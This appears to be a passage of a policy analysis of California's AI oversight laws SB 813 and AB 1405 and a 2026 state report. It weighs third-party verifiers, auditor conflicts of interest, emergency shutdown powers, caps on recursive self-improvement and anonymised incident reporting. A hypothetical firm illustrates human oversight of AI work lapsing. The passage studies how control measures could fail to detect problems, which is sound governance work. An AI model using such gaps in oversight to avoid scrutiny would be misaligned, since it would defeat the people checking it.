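SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The agency must consider whether applicants have technical staff, manage conflicts of interest, and reach conclusions free from the control of the company they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or dropping a verifier, including for lapses in cybersecurity.

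Developers do not have to hire a verifier. If a developer does and is later sued over harm from its AI, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. An early version of the bill gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would have created strong demand for verifiers, especially lenient ones. Removing it makes the law safer but gives companies less reason to hire a verifier.

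A designated verifier must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on itself, summarizing its standards and methods and describing changes in its governance or funding. The verifier may redact trade secrets on the same terms as a developer under SB 53. The law does not require the report to cover what the verifier found at any company, so legislators may not learn from it whether any developer failed an assessment.

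The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more broadly. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what the auditor must give the company it audits:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit
- steps that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
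- whether the company has followed its own safety standards within the audit's scope
- the limits of the audit, including important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received

This list is good for detecting drift. If Tennick had an internal rule that a person must read every change to its training systems, and the rule fell within the audit's scope, the auditor would have to report whether Tennick followed it. The last item would expose a company that let auditors in but hid its logs from them, because the auditor has to state in writing what access it was refused.

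But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company and keep it for at least ten years. The auditor has no duty to publish it or send it to the state. Tennick's directors could learn from the report that they had lost control of how their firm checks its work, which would be valuable if they acted on it. If they didn't, the auditor would be the only outsider who knew. AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees when they report the firm's own misconduct to the state, but not when they report that a client ignored an honest audit.

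Illinois's audit law is stronger in this respect because, starting in 2028, it will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted report. California could copy that rule without changing how auditors work.

Verifiers also need legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "safe harbors" that would protect third-party evaluators from legal threats for testing a model in good faith. SB 813 contains no safe harbor and does little for evaluators whom no company has hired.

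### What California proposed in November 2026

Two months after Newsom signed the bills, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the Government Operations Agency. The report grew out of Newsom's September order, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order convened the experts who advised on the report and required agencies to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405 faster than planned.

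The Governor of California summarized the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow, and outsiders would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more types of incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

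Verification during training and development would fill the biggest gap in SB 53's public rules, which require a transparency report only when a developer releases a model to others. An outside verifier could visit Tennick while its best model was still used only internally. Whether the visit would reveal drift depends on standards the state has not yet written. A standard that tests only whether the model can help build a weapon would not reveal that engineers have stopped reading the model's code.

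The power to order a shutdown would let the state act on bad news, which Cal OES currently cannot do. It would work poorly against gradual declines in oversight, though, because no governor would shut down a profitable company for having its engineers read 5% of code changes instead of 80%, and companies know that. Bank examiners have milder options, such as a written finding of a problem that the bank must correct, and a verifier's report could lead to something similar.

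Such a power could also make companies less candid. Prescott's argument about banks applies here, since a developer that expects to be shut down for admitting a problem has a strong reason to hide it. Aviation deals with this by having one agency receive reports and another impose penalties. California could do the same by having employees report near misses to a neutral body, such as a university, while the state uses its enforcement powers only on what verifiers find.

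### The arrangements compared

Each of these arrangements handles some of the six steps from problem to detection better than others. The table covers the hidden device program as it ran from 1997 to 2019 and verifiers under the two laws California has already passed.

| Step | Aviation reports | Hidden device reports | Delayed publication | Selected outsiders | California's verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
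| Notice | Crews know their own errors | Makers receive complaints | Depends on the firm | Experts can look for themselves | Auditors can look for themselves |
| Threshold | Any hazard, even without harm | Known injuries and malfunctions | Whatever the law makes firms file | None, if they can see ordinary records | Set by the scope of the audit |
| Candor | High, since NASA removes names and the FAA waives penalties | Probably high, with over 400,000 reports a year | Falls as the delay gets shorter | Depends on the contract | Auditors must record gaps in access |
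| Read | Two expert analysts within five days | A few officials, not always closely | Anyone, but late | A few experts | One audit firm |
| Pattern | Good for shared hazards, poor for one airline | Visible to the FDA, invisible to doctors | Visible after the delay | Good with several years of files | Good if auditors repeat the same checks |
| Act | Alerts to others, no power to order | Ample power, slow to use it | Public pressure | Warnings, within the agreement | Report goes to the company |

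For California's verifiers, the weak step is clearly acting on findings, and it is also the easiest to improve. A law could require auditors to tell the state when a company fails to correct a serious deficiency within, say, 60 days. Tennick's directors would still hear about the problem first and have time to fix it privately.

Aviation's reporting system is harder to improve for this purpose, because the anonymity that encourages people to be candid also conceals which firm they are reporting on. Combining anonymous reports with audits of named developers would work better than using either alone. Employees could anonymously report what had gone wrong in their work, and auditors could then look for the same problems at every named developer.

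### Verifiers who depend on their clients

SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the terms don't depend on the result. AB 1405 also allows reasonable pay. Banning payment by results removes the most direct kind of bribe, but auditors still have an incentive to please the company because it can choose a different auditor next year.

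Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from Tennick, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. Reporting honestly would then cost the verifier $400,000 in expected fees for the following year, even if the contract had no improper terms. The threat of losing its registration gives the verifier a reason to be honest, but the state can act on that threat only if it finds out that a report was too favorable.

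AB 1405 has some useful protections. Auditors may not check systems they helped build, and people who held a relevant job at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Lawmakers weakened another protection. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

The better remedy is for the state to choose the auditor and collect the fee itself. It could also assign two audit firms to alternate at each developer. Because state and federal examiners took turns at American banks, economists could see that one group was consistently harsher. A similar rotation would reveal lenient AI auditors, but only if the state could compare their results, and current law does not give it those results.

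### Hiding a company among five

NASA can publish details from pilots' reports without identifying the pilots because it receives so many reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 in February 2026 alone. If each published detail is true of about half the reports, it takes around 12 details to single out one of them. With only five AI developers, two or three details would single out a company. For example, "the agents were training an unreleased model" might rule out two companies, and "the company rents its computers" another two, leaving one. Readers would recognize an intrusion as well known as the one at Hugging Face without any such details.

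Lawmakers could reconsider who needs anonymity instead of letting SB 53's yearly report shrink to almost nothing for this reason. In aviation, anonymity mainly matters to pilots, who could lose their careers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue has a weaker claim to it, and readers need a firm's name to know whether it has drifted.

Naming companies would make their reports somewhat less candid. One compromise is to publish regular figures, such as the share of code that people read, under each company's name, but to publish accounts of near misses without names or revealing details. Some readers would still correctly guess which company was involved, and companies should expect that when they file. An engineer on a team of six has more to fear from being identified than the company does, so accounts from employees would need the heaviest editing.

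### Cost and security

California's government expected the auditor program in an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If five large frontier developers split the full cost, each would pay $1 million to $2 million a year, or at most 0.4% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. In practice the cost would be spread more widely, because AB 1405 covers auditors of many kinds of AI system and funds the registry through their fees.

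Companies would also pay for the audits themselves. A more serious concern is that a young audit industry may certify things it doesn't know how to measure. Third-party audits of AI systems have arisen only recently, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) points out, and Ziosi et al. agree in Carnegie's report on SB 53 that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. But counting how many code changes a person opened, and timing how long they were open, requires no new science. Regulators could start with such measures while harder ones are developed.

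The device program also shows the danger of saving money on reading reports. The FDA adopted summary reports because 15 people could not keep up, but this hid the reports from thousands of doctors who might have read some of them for free. Software could now do much of the first sorting, and an agency that received many AI reports would probably need it. A person should still read a random sample of the reports the software discards.

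Sharing files with more people makes a leak more likely. If ten outside experts each kept a copy of Tennick's records, and each copy had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Letting the experts read the files in one secure place is far less risky than giving each of them a copy.

NASA destroys the original reports so that nobody can steal the names in them. An AI agency could not copy this completely, because it would need to know which company a figure came from to track it over time. It could still destroy the names of employees who report and keep the names of companies. It could also leave model weights, training recipes and network diagrams with the developers, since none of these would help anyone notice that people had stopped checking the work.
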